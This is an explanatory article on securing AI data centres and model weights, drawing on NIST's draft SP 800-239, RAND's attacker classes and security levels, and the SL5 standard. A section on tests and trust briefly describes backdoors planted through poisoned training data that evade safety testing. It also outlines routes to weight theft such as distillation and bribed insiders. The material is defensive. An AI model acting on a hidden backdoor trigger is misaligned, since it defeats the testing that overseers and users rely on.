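# Security of AI models and data centres as a condition for trust

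## What an AI data centre holds and who depends on it

An AI data centre houses specialised computers on which companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for users. The models behind chat assistants and image generators consist largely of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through a long computation, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. In mid-2025 the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough of the right hardware can run the model.

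*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how an AI data centre works and what can go wrong in it. It is the initial public draft of Special Publication 800-239 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for federal government computer systems.

### From raw data to an answer

The developer of a language model begins by collecting training data, which includes text, images, video and documents, partly from outside sources. Developers often keep this data in object storage, which is cheap and holds each item whole under its own identifier instead of in folders. Guo and Tomlinson note that training data can be expensive to collect, generate and maintain, and that the model's quality depends heavily on it. Some of it also falls under privacy law. Copying the data gives a thief the benefit of all that spending,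 and an intruder who alters it may change the model, because everything later in the process derives from it.

Software then splits the text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model works with, and training starts. Training runs on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, of which graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. They read the tokens in large batches, measure how far off the model's predictions are, and compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Thousands of accelerators may share the work, so they constantly exchange gradients to continue from the same weights. During training, the weights, gradients and training data are all in the memory beside the chips.

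The training software exposes a less obvious asset, the algorithms. These include the model's architecture (the order and layout of its calculations) and the developer's own methods for training it well. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting frontier models, said algorithmic secrets are much harder to secure than weights because a secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code. Competitors can use stolen secrets to speed up their own research, and attackers can also use them to plan better-informed sabotage.

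At this scale, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, and one failed machine can halt a training run that lasts for weeks. The system therefore saves frequent checkpoints, which contain the current weights and anything else the run needs to restart from that point. A late checkpoint is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model, and storage may hold many of them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn that an insecure backup can defeat the protections around the running model.

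When training ends, staff choose a version and move it into production. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person approve this step, since weak controls can let an incorrect or unapproved model through by accident. Each group of accelerators that answers requests needs the weights in its own memory, so deployment creates more copies. Developers also place some copies outside their own premises, with cloud companies, at smaller sites close to users, or on customers' servers. Thiergart noted in 2025 that some weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to scale this back.

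When a customer types a question, it goes to a gateway, software that tracks usage, filters some inputs and outputs, and passes the request to a suitable server. The model generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the accelerators often have to reload the weights and a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Many services also fetch passages from a company's documents and add them to the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The customer's exposure therefore includes the documents, the cached results and the answer, as well as the question.

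The request also leaves a trace in the logs. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to record queries and API calls (requests that a customer's software sends) together with the model's responses, because this helps staff notice suspicious activity, such as an attempt to copy a model through its answers. But the log is also a second copy of what customers sent and received, and an intruder who can edit it can hide the intrusion. The European standards body ETSI addressed tampering in TS 104 033, a June 2026 specification for AI computing platforms. ETSI calls for AI-related records to be protected against alteration and deletion, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

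The assets are training data, algorithms, weights (including checkpoints), prompts and answers, and logs, though a particular site may hold only some of them. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the research institute RAND, presents a design for sites at the highest of RAND's five security levels. It summarises the assets to protect as weights, algorithms and inference data. That summary omits training data, which is consistent with a site that only runs finished models.

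### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson sort the equipment into four zones according to function.

The computing zone prepares training data, trains models and runs inference. It consists of servers full of accelerators, the networks between them, and many software libraries. The weights have to be in usable form here because the chips calculate with them.

The data storage zone holds raw data, prepared data, checkpoints and finished models. It has several layers, from fast disks inside the servers to bulk object storage, because training reads data in huge batches while inference produces a stream of small reads. The zone often takes in data from external systems and may share models or data with outside parties.

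All outside traffic goes through the access zone. This zone authenticates users and administrators, hosts the AI gateway, and contains data transfer nodes, which move large volumes of data in and out. The same zone does less in a scientific supercomputer, and Guo and Tomlinson conclude that its wider role in an AI data centre exposes it to greater threats. At some high-security sites, operators can cap the rate at which data enter or leave. Some operators run the AI gateway inside the computing zone instead, for instance to serve AI agents that work there.

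Administrators use the management zone to configure servers, allocate storage and network capacity, manage identities and schedule jobs. Much of the monitoring also happens there, usually under a security operations centre, the team and tools that watch for attacks. An attacker who gained control of this zone would have the administrators' access to the rest of the site.

### How such a site differs from other data centres

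Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with high-performance computing (HPC) systems, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, because much of the architecture of AI data centres comes from HPC. A data centre that mainly hosts websites and office software differs from an AI data centre even more than an HPC system does.

The most visible difference between an AI data centre and an ordinary one is the density of accelerators. Very fast links connect the chips within a server or rack, and a high-speed network connects the racks, so tens of thousands of accelerators can work as one machine. Many of these links use remote direct memory access, which lets one computer read or write another's memory without going through its operating system. Traffic between the machines comes in sudden bursts. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the system's complexity and speed make logging and real-time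 anomaly detection very difficult.

Accelerators also carry high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the chip, because ordinary memory cannot deliver weights fast enough. Developers have moved to less precise numbers, which save memory traffic and power but also shrink the file that a thief must carry away. A trillion weights take up about four terabytes at 32 bits each and about one terabyte at 8 bits.

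Many of these sites serve several customers, called tenants, on shared infrastructure. An operator may even divide one accelerator among tenants to keep expensive chips busy. Software barriers separate the tenants, and a flaw in a barrier can let one tenant access another's data.

A single training run may also span several sites, since one site may lack the power or cooling for it. Microsoft, for example, connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Guo and Tomlinson argue that linking sites requires exposing internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. Their argument applies less to dedicated cables than to shared lines, though even a private cable runs for long distances outside the sites' perimeters.

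The draft deliberately covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the buildings, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel to a companion effort. NIST had these subjects on its agenda in the same month. *Securing AI Data Center*, its announcement of an online workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026, lists facility construction, power, and physical and personnel security among the topics. The division is hard to maintain in practice, and Guo and Tomlinson themselves include malicious insiders, tampered hardware and attacks on cooling among the threats.

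NIST accepted comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until 25 September 2026 and had published no final version by early October. Private companies are free to ignore it, but Mondaq's legal commentary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contracts have made earlier NIST publications binding on suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that widely used security standards rest on assumptions that do not always hold for AI, so the draft addresses a subject with little existing guidance.

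### Terms for harm and attack

Security specialists classify harm by the property that an attack or fault destroys. One such property is confidentiality, which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines as preserving "authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". An outsider who copies a developer's weights breaches confidentiality, even though the model still works as before.

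Integrity means protecting information from improper modification or destruction. Researchers have shown that an attack on GPU memory can compromise integrity without any theft, by altering a model and substantially lowering its accuracy. Defective chips can also compromise integrity without an attacker, because some pass the manufacturer's tests and then return wrong results with no error message.

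The FIPS 199 standard, as reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, defines a loss of availability as a disruption of access to information or to a system. For example, an attacker might flood an AI service with unusually computation-heavy requests until other customers get slow answers or none.

These properties can conflict. Frequent checkpoints improve availability because an interrupted run can resume, but they also put more copies of the weights at risk.

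A threat model is a statement of what a defender is protecting, against whom, and what those attackers can do. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes threat modelling that starts from selected data as a form of risk assessment covering both attack and defence. For example, a developer might name the checkpoints of one training run as the asset and a contractor with a valid login to the storage zone as the attacker. Calling a data centre "secure" means little until the operator supplies a threat model, because a site that keeps out ordinary criminals may do nothing to stop that contractor.

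An attack vector is a route by which an attacker can reach an asset, such as a contractor's login or a tampered software library. NIST defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system" (quoted in OpenSSF's *Exfiltration*, 2025). Breaking in and exfiltrating are separate steps, so a defender who misses the break-in may still stop the transfer.

### Customers, model owners and operators

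Up to three parties share an AI data centre. The customer supplies prompts and documents. The model owner trained the model, or adapted someone else's with its own data. The operator runs the machines and either rents them to the model owner or sells access to models as a finished service. Each party needs protection from the other two. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma", citing *Confidential Computing for AI* by the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the conflicts pair by pair but omits the model owner's fear of customers. Guo and Tomlinson cover that fear when they describe how a model can be copied through queries.

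| Who needs protection | From the customer | From the model owner | From the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | – | Misuse or leaking of prompts and answers | Viewing of data during processing |
| Model owner | Copying of the model through mass queries | – | Inspection, theft or sabotage of the weights |
| Operator | Attacks launched from rented capacity | Malicious code in the model owner's software | – |

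Without further protection, whoever controls the machine running an AI model can read the customer's input and copy the model's weights. NVIDIA sells hardware as a remedy, so it has an interest in making this problem look large, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic trace the problem to the calculation itself. The chips combine the input with the weights, so they need full access to both. Methods exist for computing on data that stay encrypted throughout, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed. Confidential computing is meant to protect the input and weights by processing them inside a hardware-protected area that the operator cannot read.

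Operators have their own reason to want systems that prevent them from seeing other parties' data or weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a service provider that wants to assure the other parties that it has no such access. The provider then no longer has to ask them to trust its conduct, or that of every administrator it employs.

The scheme treats customers as a single party, so it leaves out the relationship between customers who share a machine. These tenants may be strangers or competitors, and Guo and Tomlinson count leaks between them among the risks of shared infrastructure.

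The roles do not always belong to separate organisations. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and operator, so a customer who distrusts the developer cannot rely on an independent operator. A hospital that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own servers keeps patient records in-house and has no secret weights to guard. But it still depends on the publisher and the download site to provide a model that nobody has tampered with.

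## Why trust in an AI system depends on its security

Most users know an AI system mainly through what other people claim about it. A developer publishes the results of a safety test, promises not to keep customers' prompts, or describes the model and its training. Users can check almost none of this from a chat window. These claims are good reasons to rely on the system only if they are true of the machines and files behind it, and security keeps them true when somebody wants to tamper with those machines or files.

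### From a claim to an answer

In a safety test, testers send a model many questions, including requests for dangerous help, and record its responses. The result applies only to the weights and configuration (system prompt, filters and numerical precision) in use at the time. A customer who reads the result months later cannot tell from it alone whether the answer she gets from the model is safe to use.

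She also needs to know that the model answering her is the one the testers examined. An intruder could have replaced it, the developer may have updated it, the operator may have compressed its weights to save memory, or staff may have released an unapproved version by mistake. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits rely on snapshots, whereas AI models change often and some keep learning from new data. They conclude that operators need automated, real-time logs wherever data pass through the system. Safety tests also examine a model at one moment, so their results become less useful with each unrecorded change.

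Tampering during training is harder to rule out. An attacker who can alter the training data may plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Careful testers could then examine the right model and still report a good result because none of their questions contained the trigger. Guo and Tomlinson observe that scarce data and high training costs force developers to rely on datasets and pre-trained models from third parties, so the customer depends on those parties' security as well.

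A privacy promise holds only if the operator handles data as stated. If a company says "We do not keep your prompts" but a forgotten log stores them, the statement is false, whatever the company intended. If an intruder copied the prompts on arrival, the statement may still be true, but it offers users little comfort. Even a careful operator may struggle to prove that it kept its word because, as Guo and Tomlinson note, the inner workings of AI models are so opaque that it can be hard to prove that a model has not memorised or leaked sensitive information.

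Trust in an AI system depends less on its security when users can check the answers themselves. A programmer who reads and runs every line of code a model writes relies little on other people's safety tests. A patient who asks about a drug dose usually cannot check the answer. No user can check privacy by using the product, because stealing a prompt does not change the answer.

### The limit in numbers

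Suppose, for illustration, that a test result is sound with probability 0.95 and that the served model is the tested one with probability 0.90. The customer needs both to be true, and the probability that they are depends on how much the two kinds of failure overlap.

An unsound test accounts for 5 percent of cases and a wrong model for 10 percent. If the two failures never coincide, at least one of them occurs in 15 percent of cases, which leaves 0.85. If they overlap as much as possible, every unsound test falls among the cases where the model is also the wrong one. Then only 10 percent of cases fail, which leaves 0.90. In symbols:

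0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85 ≤ P(both hold) ≤ min(0.95, 0.90) = 0.90

If the failures were independent, the probability that neither occurs would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Independence is doubtful when there is an attacker, since someone with administrator access might both falsify the test records and swap the model.

Improving the test from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the range to between 0.89 and 0.90, and even a perfect test gives only 0.90. Raising the other figure to 0.99 instead, through better control over which model runs, gives between 0.94 and 0.95. At these starting values, better control therefore raises the range more than better testing does. Further conditions lower the bottom of the range. If the customer counts untampered training separately, at 0.95, the range becomes 0.80 to 0.90.

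The range only measures how confident the customer can be that the test result is sound and applies to the model she is using. It is not the probability that this model is safe, since a sound test may have found the original dangerous, and a replacement may be harmless. The range is also less informative when an attacker chooses which requests to target. If he swaps the model only for one customer, who sends one in ten thousand requests, the average barely changes even though that customer always gets the wrong model.

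Techniques for raising the 0.90 include attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the code it is running, and inference verification, which checks that an answer came from the declared model.

### A well-guarded model can still do harm

Security preserves whatever the developer built, including its faults. If a model gives bad medical advice, a well-guarded data centre will deliver that same model to every customer. Security does not guarantee privacy either, because an operator can protect prompts from every intruder and still use them in ways that its customers dislike but its published terms allow.

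NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under the framework, a trustworthy system is also valid and reliable, safe, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, so security has no special rank.

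Guo and Tomlinson make a stronger claim, calling data centre security "crucial for achieving AI security and trustworthiness", though they say this in their introduction and do not argue for it. The two positions are compatible. Security may matter no more than fairness or accuracy as a quality of the finished system, but the evidence for fairness and accuracy depends on it, because those qualities were measured in a particular model and the measurements are weak evidence about a different one.

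### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or institution being judged. She therefore rejects the common demand for more trust in general. Sensible people want to trust only the trustworthy, so they need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability. For example, a customer who trusts a service that leaks her data has made a mistake, and encouraging her to trust it more would make that mistake worse.

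The argument from tests and promises concerns trustworthiness, the reasons people have. It makes no prediction about how they feel.

Security engineers use "trust" in yet another sense, as something close to a liability that good design keeps to a minimum. "Zero trust", which Guo and Tomlinson recommend, means assuming that breaches will happen and so checking every user, device and request each time. A hardware "root of trust" is a component that engineers cannot check in this way and must rely on, because it verifies the software that runs on top of it.

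But Guo and Tomlinson also expect security to change how customers feel. They write that building security in from the start creates customer trust, and that being ready for an audit strengthens it. They offer no evidence for either prediction.

### Secrecy and open weights

Security can also work against trust, since operators protect things by hiding them and people are wary of what they cannot see. O'Neill argues in the same lectures that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An operator who followed this rule could publish its threat model, test results and history of breaches while keeping the weights and passwords secret. Guo and Tomlinson suggest a similar approach called "verification-by-design", in which operators build testing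 and monitoring into a site from the start and provide transparency by sharing results continuously.

This does not fully answer the objection. An outside researcher looking for a backdoor may need the weights themselves, but every person with access to them is another possible route for theft. A company that has just had a breach can also say "We cannot discuss security" to avoid disclosing it, and if it lets customers go on believing that their data are safe, it is deceiving them.

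Openly published weights cannot be stolen, because anyone may download them. Guo and Tomlinson also credit them with letting users study and modify the model. Integrity still matters, but a hospital that runs such a model itself can check its copy. It can compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the publisher lists. If the two match, the hospital can be almost certain that it has the published file, which is much more than a customer of a closed service can establish by chatting with the model.

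The match does not prove how the publisher trained the model or whether the publisher is honest. Incidents involving malicious models on sharing platforms such as Hugging Face have increased significantly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If the hospital rents access to the same open model from a cloud company, it again sees only the answers and cannot use the public fingerprint to check what the company is running.

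### What people say worries them

Whether security affects the public's trust is a question for surveys, and the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, carried out between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. University of Melbourne researchers ran the survey with partial funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They recruited at least 1,000 adults per country from online panels and matched the samples to the population by age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, meaning to rely on their output or share information with them, and 58 percent considered the systems trustworthy. In O'Neill's terms, both figures measure attitudes, since a respondent's opinion that a system is trustworthy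 does not make it so.

About 65 percent of respondents agreed that AI systems give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52 percent agreed that they are safe, secure and ethically sound. The second figure also covers fairness, privacy and the avoidance of harm, so it does not measure doubts about security alone.

A separate question was more relevant: "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI?" Each respondent was randomly assigned to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The table shows the share who were at least moderately concerned about each outcome and the share who said they had experienced or observed it themselves.

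| Possible outcome | Concerned (%) | Experienced or observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85 | 44 |
| Loss of human interaction and connection | 83 | 55 |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 82 | 52 |
| Deskilling and dependency | 82 | 48 |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82 | 41 |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81 | 40 |
| Job loss | 80 | 42 |
| System failure | 79 | 46 |
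| Human rights being undermined | 79 | 34 |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77 | 54 |
| Disadvantage from unequal access | 76 | 40 |
| Environmental impact | 69 | 34 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68 | 31 |

Cybersecurity ranks first among the concerns, but eight others are within six points of it, and the figures combine moderately concerned people with very worried ones. It is also unclear which risks respondents had in mind, because Gillespie and colleagues give hacking and malware as examples of cybersecurity risk. Someone thinking of criminals who use AI to write malware would give the same answer as someone thinking of a break-in at a data centre.

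Cybersecurity falls to sixth place in the column for experience. This is weak evidence that breaches are less common than the outcomes ranked higher, because people can notice a wrong answer but may never find out that their prompts were stolen.

American surveys also find widespread worry about data. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Of these, 71 percent expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3 percent expected it to become more secure. But worry about data is no more common than worry about jobs. In June 2026 Pew found that 71 percent also expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

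In the February survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*) also asked the 51 percent of adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60 percent of these non-users, concern about how their personal information will be used for 54 percent, and distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 45 percent. This is better evidence than a general worry about AI, because the respondents were explaining what they actually do. But the answer about personal information also covers lawful uses by the company itself, which protection against intruders would not prevent.

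People mention security much less when they have to think of their own reasons. For *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 and asked them to explain their ratings of AI's risks and benefits in their own words. Fifty-seven percent rated the risks to society as high. Their most common main reason was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27 percent), followed by damage to accurate information (18 percent), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17 percent) and criminal or other malicious use (11 percent). Pew's account of these themes does not mention data security. Respondents were asked for one main reason and about society as a whole, so the survey would miss a worry that many people rank second or hold mainly for themselves. Even so, the contrast suggests that many people agree that security is a concern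 when they hear it in a list, but few think of it first.

### Whether the worry lowers trust

If worry about security greatly reduced trust, people who worried more should trust AI noticeably less. Gillespie and colleagues tested this idea for concern about AI's risks in general, using structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships between survey answers at once. Concern predicted trust only weakly, with a coefficient of −0.08 (a value further from zero means a stronger relationship). The coefficients were 0.11 for knowledge of AI and 0.23 for expected benefits. The strongest predictor, at 0.62, was the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate, combined with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI.

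The −0.08 does not show that security hardly matters to people, because it measures the combined effect of all the listed risks, from hacking to environmental damage. The trust score that the model is meant to explain also includes how trustworthy people think AI systems are, and so whether they consider them secure. Part of the effect of security may therefore be hidden in that score. Another part may be in the institutional score, since people who think that companies guard their data badly will probably have less confidence in those companies. One of the questions behind the institutional score is also a problem, because it asked whether there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with the use of AI, which is close to asking about trust directly.

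Differences between groups of countries are consistent with the small coefficient. Nearly the same share of people were concerned about AI's risks in advanced economies (79 percent) as in emerging economies (78 percent), but only 39 percent were willing to trust AI in advanced economies, compared with 57 percent in emerging ones. The overall level of concern therefore cannot explain the difference in trust.

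Changes over time seem to fit better with the idea that worry lowers trust, but they may have other causes. In 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 percent, while the share who considered it trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 percent. However, the two surveys questioned different people, and ChatGPT was released between them. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that wider use taught people about the tools' limitations, such as invented answers, an explanation unrelated to security.

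Gillespie and colleagues call their predictors "drivers" throughout, but they warn that their models show associations and cannot establish causes. People who already dislike AI may express concern about every risk on a list, in which case their distrust causes the worry. A general suspicion of large companies could also cause both the distrust and the worry.

People's use of AI does not always match their concerns about security. About 49 percent of US adults use chatbots and 71 percent expect AI to make their personal information less secure, so at least 20 percent must do both. In the global survey, almost half of employees admitted to using AI against their employer's policies, including by uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools. Some of them may trust the tools, while others may have been trying to meet a deadline.

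Gillespie and colleagues also asked respondents which of eight assurances would make them more willing to trust an AI system. None of the eight mentioned protection against theft or tampering. The most popular was a right to opt out of having one's data used (86 percent), and the least popular was assurance by an independent third party (74 percent). This result is awkward for the argument from trustworthiness, because an outside check, such as an audit, is one of the few ways a customer could learn whether the model being served is the one that was tested.

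An actual breach would be a better test than these survey questions, because it happens at a known time. Researchers would need to measure trust among a company's customers before and after the breach, and among similar customers of an unaffected company over the same months. None of these surveys has that design. Sales figures would be a poor substitute for measuring trust, since customers may stay with a service they no longer trust if leaving is expensive. Even a well-designed study could only measure the effect of breaches that customers hear about, because a theft that the operator conceals or never notices makes the service less trustworthy without changing how much customers trust it.

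## Attackers, security levels and the controls set against them

The likelihood of theft depends on who attempts it and what protects the target. A strong password policy stops many amateurs, but not an intelligence service that has recruited the administrator. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives developers a shared scale that sorts attackers into five classes and matches each class with a level of protection. The scale is based on records of real attacks and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

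RAND's (2024) security levels cover only theft, copying and imitation of a model's weights, not poisoned training data or other attacks on the model's integrity. A high level is therefore stronger evidence that a model is hard to steal than that nobody has altered it, although many of the same controls, such as limits on who can access the weights, also hinder tampering.

### Five classes of attacker

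RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC), which combines people, time, money, expertise and existing access. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The figures for the top class, in the last row of the table, come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Scale of one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
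| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
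| OC5 | About 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The classes describe operations, so the same state can run operations in two of them. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A data centre's safety from a particular state therefore depends partly on how much that state wants what is inside, which the operator can only guess.

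### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The researchers included most of them because they found real cases. They also included some newer AI-specific vectors that most of the experts who commented considered likely, and a few advanced ones that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software whose owner has not installed an available fix |
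| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving someone into giving up access |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
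| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor that holds the data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Strong controls in one category do not make up for weak controls in another. An operator may install every software update on the day it is released and still lose the weights to an attacker who finds a forgotten backup.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, since most thefts would need several vectors in sequence. The experts also considered whether the attacker would accept the cost and the risk of being caught. Each score is a rounded consensus, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

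Each score refers to a single operation, so an attack that is unlikely to succeed once can still be a serious threat if it is repeated. Suppose an attack vector works 5 percent of the time. If 20 attackers try it independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

In RAND's analysis, eight attack vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although the report's opening summary says "about a dozen" are open only to states. This discrepancy matters less than the experts' disagreement behind the scores. They largely agreed about purely digital attacks and the weaker classes of attacker, but gave very different answers about spying, physical intrusion, supply chains and what states can do.

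### From SL1 to SL5

Each security level is meant to defend against the attacker class with the same number. RAND generally placed a protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack vector it blocks, then adjusted the lists with experts.

A company reaches much of SL1 by using modern devices and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 mainly involves applying familiar security measures everywhere and keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. At SL3, defenders assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee, and they reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4, they build protections at the most critical points into specialised hardware instead of relying on software or general-purpose hardware. At SL5, they keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except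 for the copies that serve users.

RAND also defines the highest level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

The higher levels also require redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with an even chance of defeating each layer would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. An administrator who can switch off three of the eight layers leaves only five, and one who controls all eight makes them no better than a single layer, which is one reason insiders are so dangerous.

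### One vector from class to class

An outsider might pay an employee to help copy a model's weights. RAND points out that recruiters can pose as anyone and fit their story to the target's beliefs, so an employee who wants more openness might think he is helping a transparency campaign. Some targets never realise that they have taken a bribe. Readers can use RAND's attacker definitions and lists of measures to trace this type of attack from lower to higher security levels.

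An OC1 attacker has $1,000, a few days and no contacts inside the company. The attacker may be able to bribe someone, but probably not someone with access to the weights. SL1 reduces the risk by giving employees only the permissions they need and logging access. An employee whose job includes reading the weights still faces few obstacles to stealing them.

An OC2 attacker has $10,000 and several weeks, which is enough time to find out who does what. SL2 keeps the weights off laptops and records every sensitive interaction, so a bribed engineer would leave a record. But records mostly help after the event, and RAND excludes insiders from the threat model for SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

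Insiders come into scope at SL3 because an OC3 group can offer a much larger bribe and has ten professionals to turn a small favour, such as a borrowed login, into a deeper intrusion. Authorised staff can still run experiments, but they reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also runs an insider threat programme and hires an outside team to test what a rogue employee could achieve.

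An OC4 intelligence service can bribe or threaten employees, or have a trained spy apply for a job. At SL4, hardware therefore limits how fast data can leave the weight storage, and no single administrator can override that limit. Reviewers get time to inspect transfers before they happen, and the hardware protects the logs from editing. The company occasionally tests its employees' integrity. It also vets investors, because a state might find it easier to gain influence over the company than over its staff.

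In an OC5 operation, a bribe may be one small part of a plan that took years. The intelligence service might pay a technician only to connect a device, and use flaws unknown to the manufacturer for everything else. At SL5, nobody enters the protected area unsupervised, hardware blocks most communication, and there is no alternative way to recover a lost key. The company also protects key staff and executives against threats. Even people with approved access should be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room.

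A company cannot reach SL5 by doing more of what it does at SL2. Background checks and logs help to identify dishonest employees, while the higher levels limit what those employees can do before anyone identifies them.

### The SL3 control set

RAND described its 2024 lists as informal benchmarks for security teams to adapt, and they were too loose for an auditor to check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for that level to protect against organised crime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible.

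RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many entries in the catalogue leave details for each organisation to fill in. The entry on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation decide which ones. A control set for AI can specify actions such as exporting weights or changing the keys that protect them. An auditor can then check whether one person can export the weights alone.

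RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. This timetable is a planning estimate that no developer could have tested by early October, because RAND published the controls on 25 August 2026.

RAND has also extended its approach to the ideas behind the models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five separate levels for protecting those ideas. RAND notes that these ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a developer that met every SL3 control for weights could still lose the method for training the next model.

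### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, contains 43 controls in ten families. This is far fewer than RAND's 262 because the first version covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and specialised staff. A complete SL5 programme would need many more controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards.

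The aim is to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues want a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. A company that still had to build the site would need far longer than six months.

The design starts with a network with no connection to the outside world, though it may link several protected sites through encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Within this network, the most valuable weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing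 bandwidth is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other control fails.

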